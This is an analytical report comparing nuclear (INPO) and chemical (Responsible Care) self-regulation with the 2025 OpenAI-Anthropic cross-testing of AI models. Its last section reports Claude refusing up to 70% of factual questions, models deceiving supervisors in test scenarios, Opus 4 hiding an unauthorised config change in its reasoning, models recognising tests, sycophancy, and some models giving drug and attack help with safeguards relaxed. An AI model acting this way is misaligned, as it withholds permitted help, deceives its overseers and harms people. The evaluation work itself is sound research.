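A company that ran its reactors perfectly could still lose them if a careless operator's accident turned the public and the government against nuclear power. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how this shared risk changed the industry. Rees describes safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force for change. The book calls the new arrangement "communitarian regulation", in which an industry acts as a community with its own morality and holds its members to it.

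The operators' fear was reasonable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and spurred Germany to abandon it.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators also share the cost of accidents. If the damages exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator has to contribute to the rest. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that operators founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them notice their shared liability. He probably exaggerates the law's importance, since at the time it capped each contribution at $5 million per reactor, much less than a company would lose if its plant had to close.

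It is less clear how voluntarily the operators created INPO. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* dates its creation to two weeks after the accident, long before President Carter's commission on the accident had reported. Claims Journal attributes its creation to the commission's recommendation. Either way, the operators could expect stricter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, if they did nothing.

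When American utilities founded INPO in 1979, most had a monopoly in their own region, so they lost no customers by teaching each other how to run a reactor. Some now compete, and INPO forbids members to use what they learn from it for competitive advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to the same customers, so they would have more reason than utilities do to break such a rule.

### Inside a plant review

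The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its review procedure in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). INPO's staff and members jointly write standards that go beyond what the law requires and cover 15 areas of a plant's work. INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review and a smaller check. A full review usually involves 18 to 25 experts and also serves as a review for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident.

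Many of the reviewers come from other operators. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and staff on loan for 18 to 24 months make up about a third of its technical team. In 2025 it expected operators to supply another 650 people for short assignments. These reviewers know how plants currently work and can take good ideas back to their own plants. INPO's permanent staff guard against reviewers going easy on one another, much as the OECD's secretariat does in the bribery reviews. Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, because a problem they overlook at another company's plant could cause an accident that hurts their own company.

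The team studies the plant's data before arriving. On site, reviewers watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, attend refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They also judge how well managers lead and whether safety comes first when it conflicts with other goals. From documents alone, reviewers would learn little about a control room where people ignore the procedures.

The plant then gets an overall grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO presents the results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, where the team often adds impressions too subjective for the written report. The aim is to warn the company about a problem before it affects the plant's performance.

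The grade and report are confidential. Members may not distribute INPO's reports outside their own organisations, and INPO asks them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. INPO argues that employees speak frankly only if they trust reviewers to use the information privately and constructively. This is probably right, but confidentiality also means people who live near a plant can't find out if it has the lowest grade. In the UN review, by contrast, every recommendation is public.

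Other chief executives do discuss the results. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that they met several times a year and had to attend the meeting about INPO's evaluations. Those with poorly performing plants had to explain their problems and planned solutions to the rest. Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said. Morris was an enthusiast for INPO, but his comparison with the coal plants suggests that the process got his attention.

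Companies have to address every weakness INPO identifies, and INPO checks that they have done so. Since 2014 it has also monitored plants continuously between visits, so it can step in when performance starts to decline. Plants fall into categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70% of stations are in the category that needs the least, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. INPO wants to raise this to 90% by 2030.

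If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no penalty of this kind in its early years.

### The insurer and the regulator

A bad grade can cost a company money even though the public never sees it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, receives INPO's evaluation reports and checks them for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant. INPO says its evaluations affect members' insurance rates, but gives no figures. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. This is plausible but untested, because every operator has joined.

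The NRC can fine a company or order it to shut a reactor down, which INPO can't do. The NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules in specific areas, while INPO looks more broadly at how companies run them. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The two also exchange information. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and its staff can observe some evaluations if the plant's owner agrees. INPO keeps embarrassing weaknesses confidential, but if it finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company to report the breach and makes sure the NRC finds out if the company doesn't.

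INPO also accredits the training programmes for plant staff, but the industry doesn't have the final word. According to Gallier, panels of five decide every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation, and three members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Federal rules require such training, and the NRC checks each year that the accreditation process meets them. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that the regulator had in effect delegated some of its authority to INPO.

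### Asleep at Peach Bottom

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for more than two years before the NRC shut the plant in 1987. Zack Pate, INPO's president, later recounted the warnings in a letter to the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found clear signs of decline. Managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they thought their superiors might overrule them. INPO reported this to the chief executive and chief operating officer. It returned in December 1985, earlier than normal, and rated the plant 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter afterwards. In April 1986, Pate met them in Philadelphia to discuss an error with the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power, and the company's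 failure to train operators on similar errors at other plants. The NRC's leaders also wrote to the chief executive and met him privately that year.

In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. But the company's own investigation later collected reports of operators sleeping on shift, playing video games, and having rubber-band and paper-ball fights in the control room. On one occasion everyone in the room was reportedly asleep. INPO had repeatedly criticised the supervision of operators, but nothing in Pate's letter suggests that INPO's reviewers knew about the sleeping. The company had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. They knew about the sleeping, and after complaining to management without success, they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987.

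INPO had correctly blamed Peach Bottom's management from the start, but its private grades and meetings had not led the executives to change how they ran the company. Lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the plant's problems. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, cites a Public Citizen finding that repairs there cost $400 million between 1981 and 1985, more than at any other American nuclear plant.

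Even after the shutdown, the executives at first blamed the plant's operators and told the NRC that the problems were mainly local, which the NRC did not accept. INPO gave the plant another rating of 5 that September. At the exit meeting in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted.

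Pate then bypassed the executives and, in January 1988, wrote to the board committee that oversaw nuclear operations, which he had already briefed in person. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but blamed headquarters for it. He wrote that the company had removed the plant manager and several supervisors, but that nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The letter did not threaten to suspend the company from INPO.

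Within three weeks, the company had sent the letter to the NRC and accepted full responsibility on behalf of its most senior executives. It had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation and was looking for another to lead it. A new chief executive took over later in 1988, and the NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown cost about $250 million, including the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in NRC history.

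Some of these changes were under way before Pate wrote, and the NRC had already rejected the company's excuses, so the letter wasn't the only cause. But it gave the board a detailed account of the executives' failings from people who understood nuclear plants, and the shutdown was expensive enough to give the board a reason to read it. If AI developers reviewing one another found similar problems at one company, they would also need a board willing to listen, and probably a regulator that could stop the company from operating.

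### Whether plants became safer

American reactors run far more reliably than they did when INPO began. They operated about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years before 2010, according to Claims Journal. INPO's chapter in the NRC report puts the median capability factor, the share of its potential output that a plant can produce, at more than 93% at the end of 2024. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents were near record lows. Emergency shutdowns had also been at record lows for two years, but rose in late 2023 and early 2024.

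Running time measures reliability, which overlaps with safety because broken equipment and careless operators cause both shutdowns and accidents. But a company can also keep a reactor running by putting off an inspection. Starting the comparison in the year after the accident also makes the improvement look larger, because many plants had to close then for modifications prompted by the accident.

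INPO was one of several changes after 1979. The NRC introduced new equipment requirements and began to pay more attention to human error, and the operators gained decades of experience. They also had a financial reason to improve. Jeff Place, the INPO executive whom Gallier interviewed, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1998 modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every operator joined, so there are no similar American plants outside INPO for comparison. INPO probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but nobody can say with much confidence how much.

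### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, an inspection at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, still held in the pressurised water. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

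Andrew Kadak, a professor who taught a nuclear safety course at MIT, wrote in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment* (2006) that INPO had rated the plant a 1, its top grade. He concluded that INPO "does not have an effective evaluation program", because its reviewers should have noticed that the plant's managers were not putting safety first. Kadak gives neither a date nor a source for the grade, and INPO's secrecy makes it hard to confirm. If Kadak is right about the grade, this was a worse failure of review than Peach Bottom, where INPO at least saw that something was wrong.

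The regulator missed the problem too. NRC inspectors had rated every aspect of the plant's performance "green," according to a U.S. House hearing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* adds that on a single day in April 2002, the NRC both announced that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top performers and reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety margins.

Both failed partly because engineers mistakenly believed that acid on the hot lid would dry out and do little damage. Kadak thinks that nobody appreciated the danger of wet corrosion, and that the company would otherwise have shut the reactor down immediately, despite its poor attitude to safety. Reviewers from other plants were unlikely to correct a belief that the whole industry held. French regulators took cracks in reactor lids more seriously and, from the early 1990s, required operators to remove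 the insulation and inspect the lid each time they shut down a reactor for refuelling.

The American operators also made safety assumptions that they didn't check. An NRC task force found that a group of companies with the same type of reactor expected its members to inspect their reactor lids more closely and clean off acid deposits. The NRC accepted the group's joint response in place of separate ones from each plant. But Davis-Besse did not consider the closer inspections compulsory and had no system for tracking whether it did what the group assumed. Neither the group nor the NRC checked. AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a safeguard and each assumed that the others had adopted it.

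Kadak estimates that the damage cost the company between $600 million and more than $1 billion. The Davis-Besse case also suggests a weakness in INPO's present system. For its smaller visits, INPO now starts with a basic team of four and adjusts the number of reviewers to the plant's record, to reduce the burden on good performers. This lets it concentrate on plants with known problems, but a plant like Davis-Besse, with good grades and an undiscovered fault, would get fewer reviewers.

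### Copying the model offshore

In April 2010, an explosion on BP's Deepwater Horizon rig caused the worst offshore oil spill in American history. The government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for several months, so companies uninvolved in the spill also lost business. That August, the presidential commission investigating the spill invited two INPO officials to a meeting. According to Claims Journal, co-chair Bill Reilly told reporters that the commission might recommend a body like INPO for drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation.

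The commission recommended one in January 2011, and the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety that year. But it placed the centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation, though the commission had warned that the institute's lobbying compromised its ability to set safety standards. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its credibility. The oil companies adopted INPO's practice of sharing lessons more readily than its independence. An AI industry body that both lobbied for developers and reviewed their safety would have the same conflict of interest.

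### Start-ups outside the club

Dozens of companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, want to build new kinds of reactor, and it is unclear how many will join INPO. In April 2026, Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The government wanted reactors in the pilot to achieve a sustained nuclear reaction by July 4.

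None of the companies that replied to Camacho refused outright to join. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year, and three others said it was possible. An adviser to one of the three, Aalo Atomics, thought it was "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. The companies also have designs to protect, and INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some developers so that they can talk. But eleven suppliers had already joined the programme, and INPO had signed such agreements with seven more companies. Many of the newcomers are still years away from generating electricity and may see little point in a review of how they run a plant.

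Still, the incentives differ from those of 1979. An accident at a start-up's reactor could threaten every established operator, while the start-up has fewer reactors to lose. The start-up also benefits from the public trust other companies have earned, whether or not it pays for INPO's reviews. Outside pressure may lead some start-ups to join INPO. Insurers use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge, and most companies that seek an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet the training rule. The pilot reactors can start under the Energy Department's authority, so they may not have to meet that rule until they go commercial.

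The NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants, and Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The argument is somewhat convincing for established plants that INPO reviews closely, though Davis-Besse had good ratings too. It is much less convincing for a start-up that has never run a reactor and hasn't joined INPO.

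## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that shares in other chemical companies fell along with Union Carbide's. In polls, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the carelessness of others, much as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island.

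In October 1989, the members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions by 2000. Unlike the nuclear operators, who all joined INPO, most American chemical companies stayed out of Responsible Care, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

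### What members promised

Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of plants and workers, emergency planning, transport and customers' use of chemicals. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes required certain practices but not specific results. The pollution code, for example, required ongoing reductions in waste but didn't specify an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies set their own targets, as AI developers do in their safety frameworks.

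Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies at first had no deadline for carrying out the codes. Only the consultant who added up the figures for the whole membership knew how individual companies were doing. In a 1996 brochure quoted in *Environmental Ethics*, the association said members had to "report their progress to the public", but it didn't require them to publish their progress towards a specific goal until 1998.

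The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but by its own account it never expelled any. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied instead on thousands of meetings a year, where companies could learn from each other and laggards might feel embarrassed.

The association gradually increased the pressure on its members. In 1996 it set a deadline of December 1999 for carrying out the codes and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were behind. Some companies reportedly resigned rather than do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and share the ranking with them, but not with the public.

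The association also introduced voluntary reviews of its members in 1994. A consultant assembled a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff, walked around the plant and talked to its neighbours. But it checked only that the company had a system in place. For example, it would confirm that there was a written plan for a transport accident without judging whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and chose who saw it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

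### Members' emissions

Since 1987, American plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 chemical companies. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

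King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that requires emergency action. That size ranges from one pound for the most toxic chemicals to 5,000 pounds for the least toxic, so a pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

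Members' scores improved 0.045 points a year more slowly than non-members' (standard error 0.014). The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of company scores, which was 0.8, but it is the opposite of what the programme was meant to achieve.

King and Lenox also looked at changes in companies' total emissions. After Responsible Care began, the average non-member's yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by less than 2.

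The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade. Members could therefore truthfully report large cuts, but the comparison with non-members suggests that members would have made these cuts anyway. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may still have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it, which pushed those companies to improve. If so, comparing members with non-members makes Responsible Care look less effective than it was.

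King and Lenox's study gives no sign that members improved faster than non-members and only weak evidence that they improved more slowly. When they compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

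### Allowing for who joins

The companies that joined differed from those that stayed out, which could bias the results in either direction. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, and more effective if companies that already planned to cut pollution joined to get credit for it.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but don't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, even though nobody there has pressed for a cleanup. Any resulting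 change in the Louisiana plant's pollution should therefore be due to membership. Another instrumental variable was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before 1989, since those companies had joined for other benefits, such as lobbying.

The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another. That is questionable, because a company can reuse what it learns. Statistical tests didn't reject the instruments, but such tests can't prove them valid.

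The working paper covers 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an ordinary regression, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. After the correction for which companies chose to join, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the original gap seems to come from the kind of company that joined. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of membership was from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which rules out any large benefit.

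The results are worse for Responsible Care in the version that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013. They studied 3,278 plants over the same years and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel out roughly four years of progress. The two versions differ enough that the exact figure deserves little weight, but neither found that membership reduced pollution on average.

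### Why weak performers joined

King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than others of similar size in the same line of business. Large companies, companies with well-known names and companies in dirtier lines of business were also more likely to be members.

For a large company such as Dow or DuPont, joining made sense even if others did little, because it had so much to gain if the industry's reputation improved. King and Lenox think many dirtier companies joined for protection. After an accident, a member could argue in court that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made it harder for campaigners to tell good companies from bad ones, since all had signed the same codes. A weak company could get these benefits without following the codes, because nobody checked and the association didn't expel anyone. Economists call it adverse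 selection when a scheme attracts the least desirable members, and moral hazard when members make less effort because the scheme protects them.

This explanation fits the data, but King and Lenox inferred it from emissions and never observed companies' motives. Dirtier companies could also have joined because they had the most to learn from the others. Adverse selection can drive good members out of a scheme as bad ones join, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing in or clean ones leaving.

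Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in a working paper that membership had a worse effect at plants that had been cleaner to begin with, while some of the dirtiest may have improved a little. Some good companies may therefore have relaxed after joining, so bad companies hiding in the programme were probably not the whole problem.

Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized members that revealed just as much variety. Some companies said Responsible Care had changed little except their paperwork, and others used it mainly for publicity. But a third group found it a valuable tool, and a fourth called it a "whole new way of thinking".

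Outsiders can tell five AI developers apart much more easily than 1,500 chemical companies, so a weak developer would find it harder to hide in the group. But outsiders can't measure a developer's safeguards the way the EPA measures toxic emissions, and after an accident a developer could still cite its participation in a confidential review.

### Better results on accidents

Responsible Care also covered plant safety, where the evidence is more favourable. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument, since it affects whether a company joins but shouldn't affect accidents. They found that members' safety improved, even though the programme had no compulsory outside checks at the time.

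The difference may be due to who is harmed. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, and a bad enough one damages the whole industry. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Members therefore had more reason to follow the safety codes, and to help others follow them, than to go beyond the law on pollution. Peer review among AI developers might likewise do more to prevent a disaster that would lead to regulation of them all than to reduce harms to other people.

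### Outside certification

By 2002 the industry was arguing that critics were describing an old programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry spokesman, Yosie, as saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. His point about the new system was fair, since King and Lenox's data ended in 1996, before most of the changes. He also pointed out that the World Summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative, but that recognition is not evidence about emissions.

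In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later credited the industry with changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a system for disciplining companies that didn't comply, though it had resisted at first. King, Lenox and a colleague reported in 2005 that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. But outside certification became compulsory only in 2005, so that study can't show whether the requirement worked.

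Two later studies did test it, by comparing changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at other chemical plants over the same period. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tracked emissions from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

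These results suggest that outside reviewers are not enough to fix self-regulation. One possible explanation is that the certifiers, like the voluntary review teams before them, checked whether a company had a management system and not how much it polluted. A company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones. A compliance review of an AI developer would have the same weakness.

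### Whether expulsion changes who joins

If weak companies join because nobody will remove them, a programme that expels members should attract better ones. Lenox describes a study he did with Nash that compared four trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirtier companies had a history of expelling members who didn't comply.

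This is what the theory predicts, but four programmes are a very small sample, and they differed in other ways. The textile programme was optional even for members of its association, and Nash reports that it appealed to companies that supplied brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct. Causation could also run in the opposite direction, since an association whose members are mostly clean can expel the few bad ones without losing much income. Lenox seems right to present the link between expulsion and membership as speculation.

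The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members sell and deliver chemicals that other companies make, shows how expulsion can work. It launched its own programme in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first self-assessment deadline, but all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It voted in 1998 to make on-site audits by outsiders compulsory, and expelled nine more companies that refused them. It never published their names. The association expelled all twelve for refusing outside checks rather than failing them, so the threat mainly ensured that members let the auditors in. Nobody seems to have measured whether the distributors then became safer.

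The distributors were stricter than the manufacturers because their business depended on it. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that handled their chemicals, so a distributor that couldn't satisfy its suppliers risked losing them. Distributors were also tired of being audited separately by every supplier, and a common audit spared them that. The manufacturers' association had no such leverage over its own members. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, and a company that disliked the pressure could resign. A group of AI developers would have the same difficulty unless large customers or insurers insisted on membership.

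## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models in 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's AI models. They published the results simultaneously on August 27. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. The exercise offers some evidence of how developers behave when they examine a rival, but the companies tested only a few models and did not examine the safety frameworks that a peer review would cover.

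### How the tests worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All six models were already on the market. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The two Claude models can answer with or without this reasoning, so OpenAI sometimes tested them both ways.

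Each company chose its own tests. OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran its internal tests on Claude with minimal adjustments, all through the public API (application programming interface) that customers' software uses. Its testers could therefore send Claude prompts and read the answers, but not inspect the model's weights or training.

Both companies also relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. For example, a filter that blocks a dangerous request would prevent testers from seeing how the model itself responds. OpenAI describes relaxing such safeguards as common practice in tests for dangerous capabilities. But with the safeguards fully in place, some of the bad answers in the two reports might never have reached an ordinary user.

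OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a report on the other's models, and both reports came out on the same day, so neither company faced criticism alone. That probably made the exercise easier to agree to, but it also gave both a reason to soften their criticism.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI's tests covered six main tasks. The table also gives the main reason to be careful with each result.

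| Task | How Claude did | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a password or phrase secret | As well as o3 or slightly better | OpenAI left out versions that its own models handle differently from Claude |
| Obey the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Slightly better than o3 | Testers had found the users' messages by attacking particular models |
| Refuse harmful requests in disguise | Slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini | The automatic grader made more mistakes about Claude |
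| Tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer | Sonnet 4 did very well without reasoning, and Opus 4 much worse with it | OpenAI's models had to work without a type of instruction that helps them |
| Answer factual questions from memory | Few errors, but refused up to 70% of the time | The models could not look anything up |
| Avoid deception under pressure | About as well as OpenAI's models | OpenAI had designed most scenarios to catch its own smaller models |

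The Claude models' 70% refusal rate was the most striking result. In one set of short factual questions, both Claude models declined a third of the history questions. On music questions, Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they got more questions right but also made many more mistakes. Among the questions they answered, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

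Whether it is safer for a model to decline or to answer depends on what one wants from it. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. One that answers 30 questions out of 100 makes 15 mistakes, while one that answers all 100 makes 50 mistakes but gives 35 more correct answers. OpenAI considers a refusal better than a wrong answer when a model is unsure, yet it also complained that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. Anthropic could reasonably weigh refusals against wrong answers differently. The companies had not agreed on how often a model should decline to answer, so OpenAI could measure the difference but couldn't show that Claude had failed.

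OpenAI tested for deception using 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and ran each scenario 100 times per model. In one, the model can get a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that using it would produce a much better result. In another, the model is given an impossible programming task, and the test checks whether it claims to have succeeded. The two companies' models did about equally well overall. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least often, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse.

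OpenAI also noticed that o3 and Opus 4 reasoned differently about deception. When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this down, which makes the lie easier to catch. Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even while it misled the supervisor. In one run it planned to explain an unauthorised change "without directly admitting to config manipulation". This finding could be valuable to Anthropic, since a company that relies on reading its model's reasoning needs to know when that reasoning is evasive. Having its own models for comparison made the pattern easier for OpenAI to see.

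Some of the models realised they were being tested. OpenAI points out that this may have affected their behaviour, so a low rate of deception is only weak evidence about what a model would do when it thinks the situation is real.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most of what Anthropic measured, meaning it behaved more as its developer intended. No model from either company showed extreme misalignment.

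The other three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did worse than comparable Claude models, particularly when a simulated user asked for help with something harmful. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they were more willing to cooperate and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. IBTimes UK reported that they also complied with requests for help with terrorist attacks. These failures are serious, but they occurred in simulations with some safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a real user could get the same help.

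Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong or in danger. In its response, OpenAI treated sycophancy as one of the areas where its models had room for improvement. Anthropic's less conventional tests covered whistleblowing, spirituality and what it called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI said these tests were useful because they went beyond what it prioritised in its own testing.

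### Harsh or lenient

The tests OpenAI chose mostly favored Anthropic's models. Its deception scenarios and many of its adversarial prompts came from earlier attempts to break OpenAI's own models, and weaknesses found in one model don't necessarily exist in another. OpenAI said that Claude's good results on conflicting instructions were to be expected for this reason.

But some differences could have hurt Claude's results. OpenAI knew its own models better, and it acknowledged that this and unequal access made a fair comparison difficult. Its automatic grader also tended to fail answers that steered the user away from a harmful request without bluntly refusing, and Claude gave such answers more often. In one example, a landlord wanted help concealing discrimination against tenants, and the grader failed Opus 4 for replying with legitimate criteria for choosing tenants and an explanation of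 the law.

OpenAI reviewed many of these answers by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini. It reported this even though the raw scores favoured its own models. Anthropic was similarly candid in reporting that o3 did better than Opus 4.

Anthropic's results call for the same caution because Anthropic also used tests it had developed in-house. A model can do badly on an unfamiliar test because of how the test presents the task, and Anthropic had less experience with OpenAI's models than with its own.

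So neither company seems to have used the exercise to attack the other. Reciprocal leniency is harder to rule out, because both companies had volunteered and each knew that the other was writing about its models at the same time. But anyone with an account could run similar tests on the same models, so hiding an obvious weakness would have been risky. Reviewers of a confidential system would be under less pressure to be honest.

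The reports also contained few recommendations. The closest to one in OpenAI's report was a statement that Claude's refusals on factual questions deserved "specific attention" in future, with no target or deadline. Governments in the UN review readily accept recommendations this general.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests ended, and reported that it was substantially better on sycophancy, hallucination (stating false information as fact) and resistance to misuse. Anthropic's tests had covered at least two of these, sycophancy and misuse. This is consistent with the exercise having worked, but does not show that it did.

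None of the improvements in GPT-5 can be traced to the exercise, and OpenAI's account suggests they had other causes. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, that reducing sycophancy was already a major effort, and that its internal tests had produced similar results about how strong reasoning models were. It attributed part of the improvement on misuse to a new training method called Safe Completions. A month also leaves little time to change a model in response to a rival's findings, though OpenAI could have made some late adjustments.

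OpenAI's report doesn't show that Anthropic's tests made a difference, because it mentions neither a weakness that OpenAI hadn't known about nor a fix that OpenAI had planned for later and brought forward. The UN review's success stories had the same problem.

The exercise had a clearer effect on testing. OpenAI said it re-examined some of its internal evaluations as a result. It also found many errors in the grading of Claude's answers, which showed that its grader handled tactful refusals badly. If OpenAI corrects the grader, its tests of its own models should also become more accurate, a modest benefit of the kind peer review is supposed to produce.

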